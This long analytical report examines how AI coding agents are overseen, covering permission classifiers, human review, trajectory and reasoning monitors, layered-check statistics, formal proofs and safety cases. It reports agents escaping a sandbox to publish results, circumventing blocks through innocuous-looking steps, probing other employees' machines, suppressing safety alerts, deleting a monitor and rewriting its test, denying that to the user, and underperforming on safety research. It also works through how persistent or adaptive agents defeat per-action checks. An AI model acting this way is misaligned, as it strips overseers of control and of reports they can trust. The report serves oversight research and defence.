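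The test conditions also limit what the result can predict. The attackers had refined their methods against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to auto mode, as a determined attacker would. Ten runs of one scenario are less informative than ten different scenarios. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards that each company builds into its browser products. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the figures.

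Willison asked for more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem. On 27 August, he shared a security researcher's report that an attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time.

### Replacing human review or improving it

Anthropic responds to inattentive reviewers by giving most of their decisions to a classifier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should improve human review instead. In their view, people review agents badly largely because developers have designed the task badly. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the task wears down the abilities it requires.

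The argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. A developer who lets an agent write all the code gradually loses touch with it. When the agent asks for permission to change the database, the developer no longer knows enough to answer.

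Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train later models on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, this training will favour agents that sound confident, which makes careful review even harder.

They propose changes to the review itself and to the working day around it:

- The agent finishes a logical unit of work, and the reviewer then examines all the changes together.
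- Before a serious decision, the reviewer records their own view without seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question about what the approval assumes.
- The organisation plants known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. A reviewer who misses one takes a break or moves to another task.
- People regularly do some of the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it.
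- The reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

The last proposal would change coding agents a great deal, since the person who answers the prompts is usually the one waiting for the result. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

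Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan the user has to keep in mind. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these help, but note that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust an agent more because it gave one.

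Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for decisions that need it, and they support automatic checks of properties that don't require judgement. But they disagree with auto mode's use of a model to decide what the user would have wanted. That decision requires judgement, and it is the one the classifier most often gets wrong.

Anthropic's tester study compared the classifier with people answering a stream of separate prompts, the arrangement Mitchell and colleagues criticise, so it doesn't show how well people would do under a better one. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests they might do better with fewer, larger decisions. But breaks and rotation alone look inadequate, since testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewing work in batches also comes too late for actions that can't be undone, so those would still need approval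 one at a time.

Mitchell and colleagues draw their proposals from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and their position paper doesn't test them on coding agents. An experiment could settle part of the dispute by planting the same dangerous commands among those that people check under a redesigned review process. Until someone runs it, the evidence favours the classifier over the permission prompts most users had, but doesn't show that it beats the best review people could provide.

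Some users already divide the work by risk. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. The irony of automation applies here too, because someone who lets the classifier handle everything else gets little practice reviewing commands.

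## A long-running model that got past checks on single actions

Codex Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode mostly judge one proposed action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that got past checks on single actions. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not shown, and OpenAI paused access to it.

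In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked this, but the model searched for about an hour, found a weakness in it and published the results.

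OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they couldn't get out of the sandbox. They had stayed inside it partly because they gave up easily. A fixed check gives a guarantee only if the software has no exploitable faults, and a persistent agent tests that assumption much harder than one that stops at the first error.

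In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A check blocked its first attempt. The model then got around the check through steps that each looked acceptable. It told the user it was doing this and also said so in its reasoning.

### Why persistence weakens a check on each action

Suppose a check misses 10% of dangerous attempts, and its verdicts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

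1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 52% for seven attempts. The table compares this check with one that misses only 1%.

| Dangerous attempts | Check misses 10% | Check misses 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 7 | 52% | 7% |
| 22 | 90% | 20% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A miss rate that is low enough for an agent that tries once can be too high for one that keeps trying. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% over seven attempts, the check would have to miss no more than about 0.7% of attempts.

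An agent that only repeats a request will do worse than this, because real verdicts aren't independent, but one that learns from denials can do better. If its chance of getting through starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points after each denial, it has an 87% chance of getting through at least once in seven attempts. If the software stops it after three denials, the chance is 39%. Limits on repeated denials, which both Codex and Claude Code have, therefore matter most against agents that adapt.

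These limits have no effect if the check approves every step. Suppose an agent requests permission to export some customer records for a test, later to copy the test data into the documentation folder, and finally to publish the documentation. Each request has an ordinary purpose, but together they put customers' details on the internet. A reviewer that sees the earlier steps, as Auto-review's does in shortened form, might detect this, but only if it evaluates where the sequence is leading as well as whether the next action is allowed.

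### Safeguards that follow the whole run

OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards before restoring access. It turned the failures it observed into new tests, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use. These tests resemble real work more closely than the old ones, but they can only be based on failures that somebody noticed.

The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run grew longer. It trained the new model to remember them, and the model then followed them for longer. This training addresses failures caused by forgetting, such as losing track of an instruction to post only to Slack, but it wouldn't stop a model that remembers a restriction and works around it.

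The largest change was a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

The pause depends on that extra visibility because the user has to decide whether hours of work add up to an attempt to get around a rule, which is harder than answering an ordinary permission prompt. Frequent pauses could also lead to approval fatigue. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

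To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replays weren't exact, because the model didn't always attempt the same thing and the researchers couldn't perfectly reconstruct each environment.

OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it replayed. If there had been 20 serious attempts and the safeguards had caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The replayed situations had also prompted the redesign, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of failure.

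The examples of low-severity misses are more worrying than that label suggests. In one, the model started a second Codex session with its approval and sandbox protections turned off, although it didn't need to. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried to log in to some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The harm was small partly because the login attempts failed and the command timed out before taking effect.

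OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the AI commentator thezvi objects that the company seems to have accepted that its models will try to escape their sandboxes, even as it tries to train them not to.

### Which decisions need a person's attention

A monitor that watches for broken rules can miss a decision that breaks no rule but would matter to the user. For example, an agent analysing survey data might drop incomplete records, which changes the group of people the results describe. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can find such decisions and point to the evidence for them.

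The benchmark has three sets of 100 software tasks:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's description but left the code that implements them. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the description no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program that contradict its description but still pass its existing tests. One replaces exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what a score measures.
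- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user eventually objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to that point and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. On FeedbackTrace, the best two cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 55% of sessions, and the worst did so in 34%. On SilentSwap, two other models graded the monitors' understanding of what had changed, and scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1.

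Monitors also did worse on longer sessions. On average, three of the models found relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions and 42% of the longest third. Longer sessions may be harder for other reasons, so length may not explain the whole decline. But the sessions averaged only about 54,000 tokens, and an agent that works for days can produce far more.

Organising the evidence helped the monitors. The researchers wrote software that groups the record into units, each linking what the user asked for, what the agent did and what came back, and then arranges the units by task. The software makes no model calls, so it adds no model judgements. With it, all eight monitors found relevant evidence in more FeedbackTrace sessions, and the best reached 61%. In the longest third of sessions, the three-model average rose from 42% to 53%. However, one model became slightly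 worse at explaining which decision needed checking.

The team also connected the software to Codex in five research tasks. In one, checks of an online service had passed only because they reused old responses. Codex mentioned this only after the added review prompted it to look at the records. Five chosen cases can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

Like the tests of CriticGPT, FeedbackTrace leaves out anything that no one noticed. The results still suggest that a trajectory monitor can miss the important part of a record even when it is given the whole record.

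### Oversight inside AI laboratories

A monitor's warning is useful only if it reaches someone in time for them to act. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the whole system of people, software and policies around a laboratory's internal coding agents. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford and the AI safety organisation SaferAI, used methods that engineers developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These methods are meant to identify dangers that arise from how the parts of a system interact, even when no single part fails.

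Review may come too late. The public documents the team used describe monitoring that begins after a session has ended. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with review about 30 minutes later, while people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week. By then, a colleague may already have merged the code. If an agent works for two days and review waits until it finishes, a harmful action in the first hour goes unexamined for almost two days. OpenAI's trajectory monitor avoids this delay when it pauses a running session.

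Monitors can also become outdated. When a laboratory gives its staff a new model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitor's thresholds and instructions still reflect the old model. OpenAI's earlier tests and controls, for example, suited agents that stopped when the sandbox blocked them, unlike the long-running model.

Carlucci and colleagues' third concern is the agent's account of its work. A reviewer usually receives the code together with the agent's explanation, and may check only that the two match instead of judging the code independently. They argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. For a similar reason, Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from the auto mode classifier's input, but people reviewing pull requests normally still see them.

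Several controls can weaken together over time. Staff add exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the number of pull requests grows. Each decision may be sensible, but they all reduce the margin for error. Agent-written tests and documentation also accumulate in the codebase, and any misunderstanding in them becomes part of the standard for judging the agent's next change.

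The analysis identifies ways oversight could fail but doesn't measure how often it does. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic developer from public documents, which describe how work is supposed to happen, and they deliberately didn't rank the dangers. Their account of gradual weakening assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. To find out whether this weakening happens in practice, they suggest that auditors track figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the volume of agent-written code per reviewer.

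### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models plan in a written chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it can sometimes identify why an agent did something, which the actions alone may not reveal. Deleting a database looks dangerous whatever the motive, but poor work on a safety experiment may look the same whether the agent tried and failed or held back on purpose.

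OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's reasoning was less reliable to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave monitors the reasoning alone, the actions alone or both, and asked them questions about what the model had done. The scores combined the share of true cases a monitor caught with the share of innocent cases it cleared.

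Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none, so the evidence was missing. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's own do, generally did worse.

Astra can also change how it reasons when asked. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to think, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

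Models' ability to control their reasoning changed quickly. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, managed it only 0.3% of the time, which OpenAI considered encouraging. That figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's because it was for reasoning chains of 10,000 characters, and longer chains are harder to control. The accompanying study also found that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning, but Astra's control increased during it, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why.

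A model that must write out its reasoning to do something difficult will leave evidence, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. But the range of tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning has grown. According to the AI publication Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve, without any written reasoning, mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no written reasoning.

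OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal Codex tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But the monitor that raised those flags relied on the models' reasoning. If it was less than half as likely to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour as Sol's, the true rates could be equal. The evasion tests don't show a gap that large, but they do mean that some of the drop in flags may come from missed misbehaviour.

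Losing readable reasoning would weaken a stack of checks most where its other layers are weakest. OpenAI counts on monitoring of reasoning, among other things, to catch the scheming that Auto-review would miss. The long-running model was easier to understand because it openly wrote that it was getting around a check. If a model did the same without writing it down, the monitor would have to infer its purpose from a series of acceptable steps.

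*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI later found a problem of this kind in Astra. Researchers noticed that the model added needless requirements and abandoned working solutions when helping with safety research. In a test with matched coding tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Most of the original sessions contained no obvious decision to hold back, and the monitors didn't flag them as misalignment. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that this was strategic and suggests that the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly.

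OpenAI is studying activation monitoring as an alternative. It reads the numbers inside the network while the model works, as the probe in Anthropic's jailbreak filter does, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company will withhold further scaling if its ability to monitor alignment falls below a certain level, which he didn't specify. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, although monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular sabotage attempts.

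### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Readable reasoning doesn't help if a warning in it never reaches a person. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work had weakened the systems used to monitor them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the cases to 3 and 6 October.

In the first case, a researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post in Slack. The agent concluded that this didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then changed its mind and had a subagent suppress them. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received the alerts. In the second case, a GPT-6 Astra agent was told never to disable the monitor. It passed the job to a subagent with a looser requirement, and both agents then treated the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced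 a test that required monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user asked, Astra denied having removed the monitor.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off. OpenAI could therefore monitor those agents but not the deployments they launched. The second Codex session in the July replay, which OpenAI had classed as a low-severity miss, was an early example of an agent starting another with fewer protections.

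OpenAI has since given Auto-review specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each kind of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. Under the new instructions, a model still has to recognise each attempt, even one that looks like a routine change to a configuration file. Keeping the monitor's settings and alert lists where the agent has no permission to change them would let a fixed check block those changes without relying on a model's judgement.

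## How errors combine across layers and what the tests establish

Keeping a monitor's settings where an agent can't change them puts a fixed check around a learned one. Most of the arrangements described so far combine fixed and learned checks. The table compares these arrangements, and its last column gives the strongest assurance that the published evidence supports for each.

| Case | Human input | Who judges | When | What the judge sees | Kind of test | Strength of assurance |
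|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Written principles, plus human labels for helpfulness | Feedback model | During training | A prompt and two answers | Crowdworkers compare finished models | Measured preferences |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Written rules on content | Filters | Before and during an answer | The conversation | Synthetic attacks, human attackers, real traffic | Measured rates |
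| Partitioned supervision | Specialists rule out answers | One specialist per question | After the model answers | A question in or near their field | Exclusions generated from answer keys | Statistical estimate, if the draw is random and the experts are right |
| Question tree | Choices and rankings | The user | Before the agent starts | One small question at a time | Simulated users, one real user | Measured scores |
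| CriticGPT | Planted bugs, ranked critiques | A person helped by a critic | After the code is written | Code and critique | Planted and known bugs | Measured rates |
| Codex code reviewer | Written instructions | A model, then the code's author | Before merging | The change, the repository, results of running code | Known bugs, authors' responses | Measured rates |
| Amplification | Ways to split questions and combine answers | A person helped by copies of the model | During training | Answers to smaller questions | Toy problems, with a program as the person | Measured accuracy |
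| Prover-estimator debate | One judgement per debate | A person or a model standing in for one | During training | One small disputed claim | Theorem | Proof under strong assumptions |
| Codex Auto-review | The user's messages, a policy | A second agent | Before an action leaves the sandbox | The request and a shortened record | Synthetic cases, real approvals | Measured rates |
| Claude Code auto mode | The user's messages, rules in prose | A classifier | Before most commands | User messages and proposed actions | Real and synthetic cases, paid testers | Measured rates |
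| OpenAI's trajectory monitor | Decisions on paused runs | A monitor, then the user | During the run | The trajectory so far | Replays of past failures | Measured on a small set |
| Sandbox | Permitted folders and networks | Ordinary software | At every attempted access | The access requested | Attempts to break out | Guarantee, if the software and settings are correct |

Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and auto mode caught 83%, but these rates can't be used to rank the two systems. OpenAI tested auto-review on synthetic cases, while Anthropic tested auto mode on real actions that someone had refused or flagged. Syed and colleagues caution against directly comparing defences that work at different layers, and note that studies of agents differ in their tasks, reporting and assumptions about attackers.

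The sandbox and the debate theorem offer the strongest assurance, but neither covers whether the user would want a particular action. The table has only measured rates for that question.

### Which check has the last word

The effect of adding a check depends on what happens when two checks disagree. Let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates and f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates, and suppose for now that their errors are unrelated. If either check can block an action, a harmful action has to get past both, and so does a harmless one:

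misses = m₁m₂

false alarms = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

If the second check can overrule the first one's blocks, an action stops only when both object. The formulas then swap:

misses = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

false alarms = f₁f₂

The table applies this to checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions and stop 1% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| One check | 10% | 1% |
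| Two checks, either can block | 1% | 1.99% |
| Two checks, both must object | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three checks, two must object | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two votes out of three beats a single check on both measures, but it triples the computation.

Auto mode's second stage can overrule its first, so adding it cut false alarms but raised misses. Auto mode's scan of incoming text is closer to an extra veto. Anthropic says the scan and the classifier "compound" because a prompt injection has to get past both. But multiplying their miss rates would overstate the protection, because the scan only adds a warning and Claude may still follow the injection.

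Ten of these checks, each able to veto an action, would in theory let through one in ten billion harmful actions and stop about 10% of harmless ones. The first figure isn't credible, because it depends entirely on the assumption that the checks' errors are unrelated.

### Whether two checks miss the same things

If two checks tend to miss the same actions, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + c√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

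where c is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same actions. For two checks that each miss 10%, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

Anthropic's tester study lets us measure such an overlap, because people and auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The totals that Anthropic reports are enough to fill in the whole table:

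| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands auto mode blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so some commands probably looked harmless enough to get past both. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming each command was a separate trial.

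Together, the testers and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The overlap in their errors explains part of this small gain, but even testers with unrelated errors would have added only about ten more, because they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. To add much, a second check must catch a reasonable share of dangerous commands as well as make different errors from the first.

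The errors of two versions of the same classifier overlap much more. In Apollo Research's test on unseen attacks, the new version of auto mode missed about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but only about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12% of these attacks, its rate across all of Apollo's test sets, then about 6% got past both versions. If their errors were unrelated, less than 1% would have.

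Models with different origins can share errors too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of similarity based on how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. The correction for chance is necessary because two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated.

The researchers found that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. That trend could cancel out the benefit of better checks. In a hypothetical example, two checks each improve from a 10% miss rate to 5%, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The share missed by both then increases from 1.9% to 2.6%. A developer therefore can't judge a stack by the scores of its separate parts.

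Choosing models from different developers might lower the correlation, although the same trend suggests that this will help less as models improve. It also can't supply missing facts. When auto mode's classifier lacked information about whether a repository was public, a different model reading the same record would have lacked it too.

Checks that read different evidence are more likely to fail on different cases. Anthropic considers its action classifier complementary to monitoring a model's reasoning. The classifier may catch a rule-breaking action proposed by a model that conceals its reasons, and the reasoning monitor may catch a model whose actions look innocent but whose reasoning reveals its purpose. Both checks can still fail if a model takes innocent-looking steps and writes little down. To find out how often this happens, a developer would have to apply both checks to the same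 bad runs and count those that both miss.

### What the sample sizes allow

Every rate in these calculations comes from a limited test. Auto mode missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Its true rate could therefore be anywhere from about the same as Auto-review's on OpenAI's synthetic cases to three times as high, even before accounting for differences between the two tests.

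Trajectory Labs found no successful prompt injections in 720 attempts, which consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If n independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.4% for 720 attempts. But the repeats may not be independent, because a scenario that fails once may fail nearly every time. If the repeats add no information, there are only 72 observations, and the upper limit is about 4%.

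The truth probably lies somewhere between. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a set of repeated runs is worth with

n / [1 + (k − 1)c]

where k is the number of runs per scenario and c is now the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, 720 runs are worth about 131 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 2.3%. Because every run had the same outcome, the results themselves can't reveal the correlation.

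Testing more scenarios would tighten the limit more reliably than repeating the same ones. By the same rule, showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 different harmful cases without a miss. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would need to collect about 30 million ordinary actions to find 3,000 harmful ones, and people would have to recognise every harmful one. Synthetic cases remove that difficulty, but the resulting limit applies only to cases generated by the same process.

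### How often a block is correct

The rarity of harmful actions also changes what a block means. If a share b of actions is harmful, and a check has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of its blocks that are correct is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The table uses the rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode's original classifier, 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Share of blocks that are correct |
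|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates in every row. Almost all of its blocks would be correct on a test set where half the actions are harmful, but about 49 in every 50 would be mistakes on traffic with one harmful action in 10,000.

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely change this. In the last row, even if the classifier caught every harmful action, only 2.4% of its blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct at the existing miss rate, it could block at most about one in 12,000 harmless actions.

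A check that makes this many mistaken blocks can still work well if an agent has to deal with them, but it can work badly if a person does. Anthropic notes that a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to only a single retry, because Claude finds another route. An engineer who gets 49 false alerts for each real one will probably start ignoring them.

### When past results no longer apply

A bound estimated from past traffic stops holding when the distribution of actions changes, and a new model can change that distribution immediately. For example, when OpenAI introduced its long-running model, records of earlier models that gave up when the sandbox blocked them provided little evidence of how well it would withstand an hour of persistent attempts to get around it.

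An attacker can search for a case on which the check fails, which makes the tested distribution irrelevant. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the possible wordings of an attack. Someone who can try random wordings in private has a 95% chance of finding one that works within about 300 attempts, and can then use it repeatedly. The filter will then miss close to 100% of this attacker's messages, even though it still misses only 1% of random wordings. The attackers in the Trajectory Labs test didn't adapt to auto mode, so the 0.4% and 4% limits don't apply to attackers who do.

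Training an agent against a check similarly selects for behaviour the check misses. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions in every million, and a monitor catches 99 of them. The developer penalises whatever the monitor catches, and training eliminates 99% of that behaviour. About one detectable harmful action remains, plus the one the monitor always missed. The monitor's miss rate has risen from 1% to about 50%, even though the agent is much safer. If the undetected behaviour helps the agent score well, training may also make it more common.

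One reason to keep some checks out of training is that a model could learn to hide what they are meant to detect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training. If a grader penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, the model could learn not to write them down, and a monitor that relies on the reasoning would then miss them.

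Developers can also keep repeating the tests with newer models. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its training systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests are much more relevant to the next model than old traffic is, but a model that holds back during them would make the containment look stronger than it is.

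### What a proof can cover

A proof doesn't rely on a sample, so it holds for every input an attacker or a new model might produce. Formal verification means proving that a program satisfies a precise specification, with software checking each step of the proof. For the function that should open files only inside "/safedir", the specification might be:

For every path p, if the function opens p, the file that p leads to is inside "/safedir".

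A proof would rule out the similarly named folder, the symbolic link, and any trick the programmer hadn't considered. An agent could write both the function and the proof, and nobody would have to trust the agent, because a separate program would check the proof. Repeated attempts can eventually get past a learned check, but a sound proof checker rejects false proofs no matter how many times the agent tries.

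The guarantee still depends on the proof's assumptions. Suppose the function checks that a link leads to a file inside the folder and then opens it, and the proof assumes the link doesn't change in between. If another program redirects the link after the check, the function can open a file outside the folder, even though the proof's logic is valid.

The specification can also omit something that its author took for granted. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. An agent optimised to satisfy the specification could exploit such an omission much as it would exploit an error in a reward model.

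Sorting has a complete specification, but "Tidy up my project without deleting anything I need" doesn't, because no program can look up everything the user needs. An engineer could substitute a rule, such as allowing a deletion only if a copy of the file exists where the agent can't alter it. Software can enforce this for every deletion, so the user can recover from a bad one. But the rule doesn't identify which files are worth keeping, and a backup can't undo the publication of private data.

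Learned checks can take into account what the user wants, but they can misjudge it. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review gives up the determinism of traditional security systems for expressivity. It can consider whether a user really asked for something, which a permission list can't express.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that enforces a monitor's decision with a fixed check. Each research job has an ID, and the software that runs the models checks that the job still has permission to continue. When a monitor decides to stop a job, Control Room withdraws that permission. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that the model's output ends within 35 seconds, and that the software denies all requests if Control Room is unavailable. OpenAI put this check in the shared software because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold critical protections.

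The time limit starts only when a monitor decides to intervene, so it doesn't limit harm the monitor misses. Stopping the model's output also doesn't undo commands the agent has already run.

### Safety cases for training runs

A developer deciding whether to continue a training run has to combine these kinds of evidence, and one way to do so is a safety case, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

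The idea became more urgent after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to construct as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

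To see how such an argument could work, suppose a developer claims that a training run is unlikely to produce an undetected escape from its cluster of computers. The claim might depend on three others, with invented figures:

1. The model will make no more than 1,000 serious escape attempts. Tests of earlier checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, support this.
2. Fewer than 0.1% of attempts will succeed. In 3,000 simulated attacks on the containment, none got out.
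3. The monitor will miss fewer than 10% of successful escapes. It caught all 30 in a test.

Multiplying these limits gives at most 0.1 undetected escapes on average. But an agent capable of escaping may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the successful escapes, the maximum rises to 0.5, and if the agent also makes ten times as many attempts, it rises to five. Writing out the argument lets a critic identify the assumption that matters most, though it doesn't make the assumptions true.

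OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, they recommend removing training tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandboxes. They also recommend a live monitor with high recall and records that agents can't alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

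An automatic pause protects against an inattentive person but makes false alarms more disruptive. A monitor tuned for high recall will probably produce many false alarms, and each one that nobody answers could halt a costly run. The team would then have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

The guidelines also give several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, a separate veto over each run. They would all read the same safety case, so a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw could mislead them all. The chance of everyone approving a dangerous run may therefore not fall as quickly with each added veto as it would if their judgements were independent. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally extend veto power to the board and technical staff, which would at least bring in people with different knowledge and incentives.

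thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that they rely on listing risks. If a danger isn't on the list, nobody gathers evidence about it, and the case can look complete without it.

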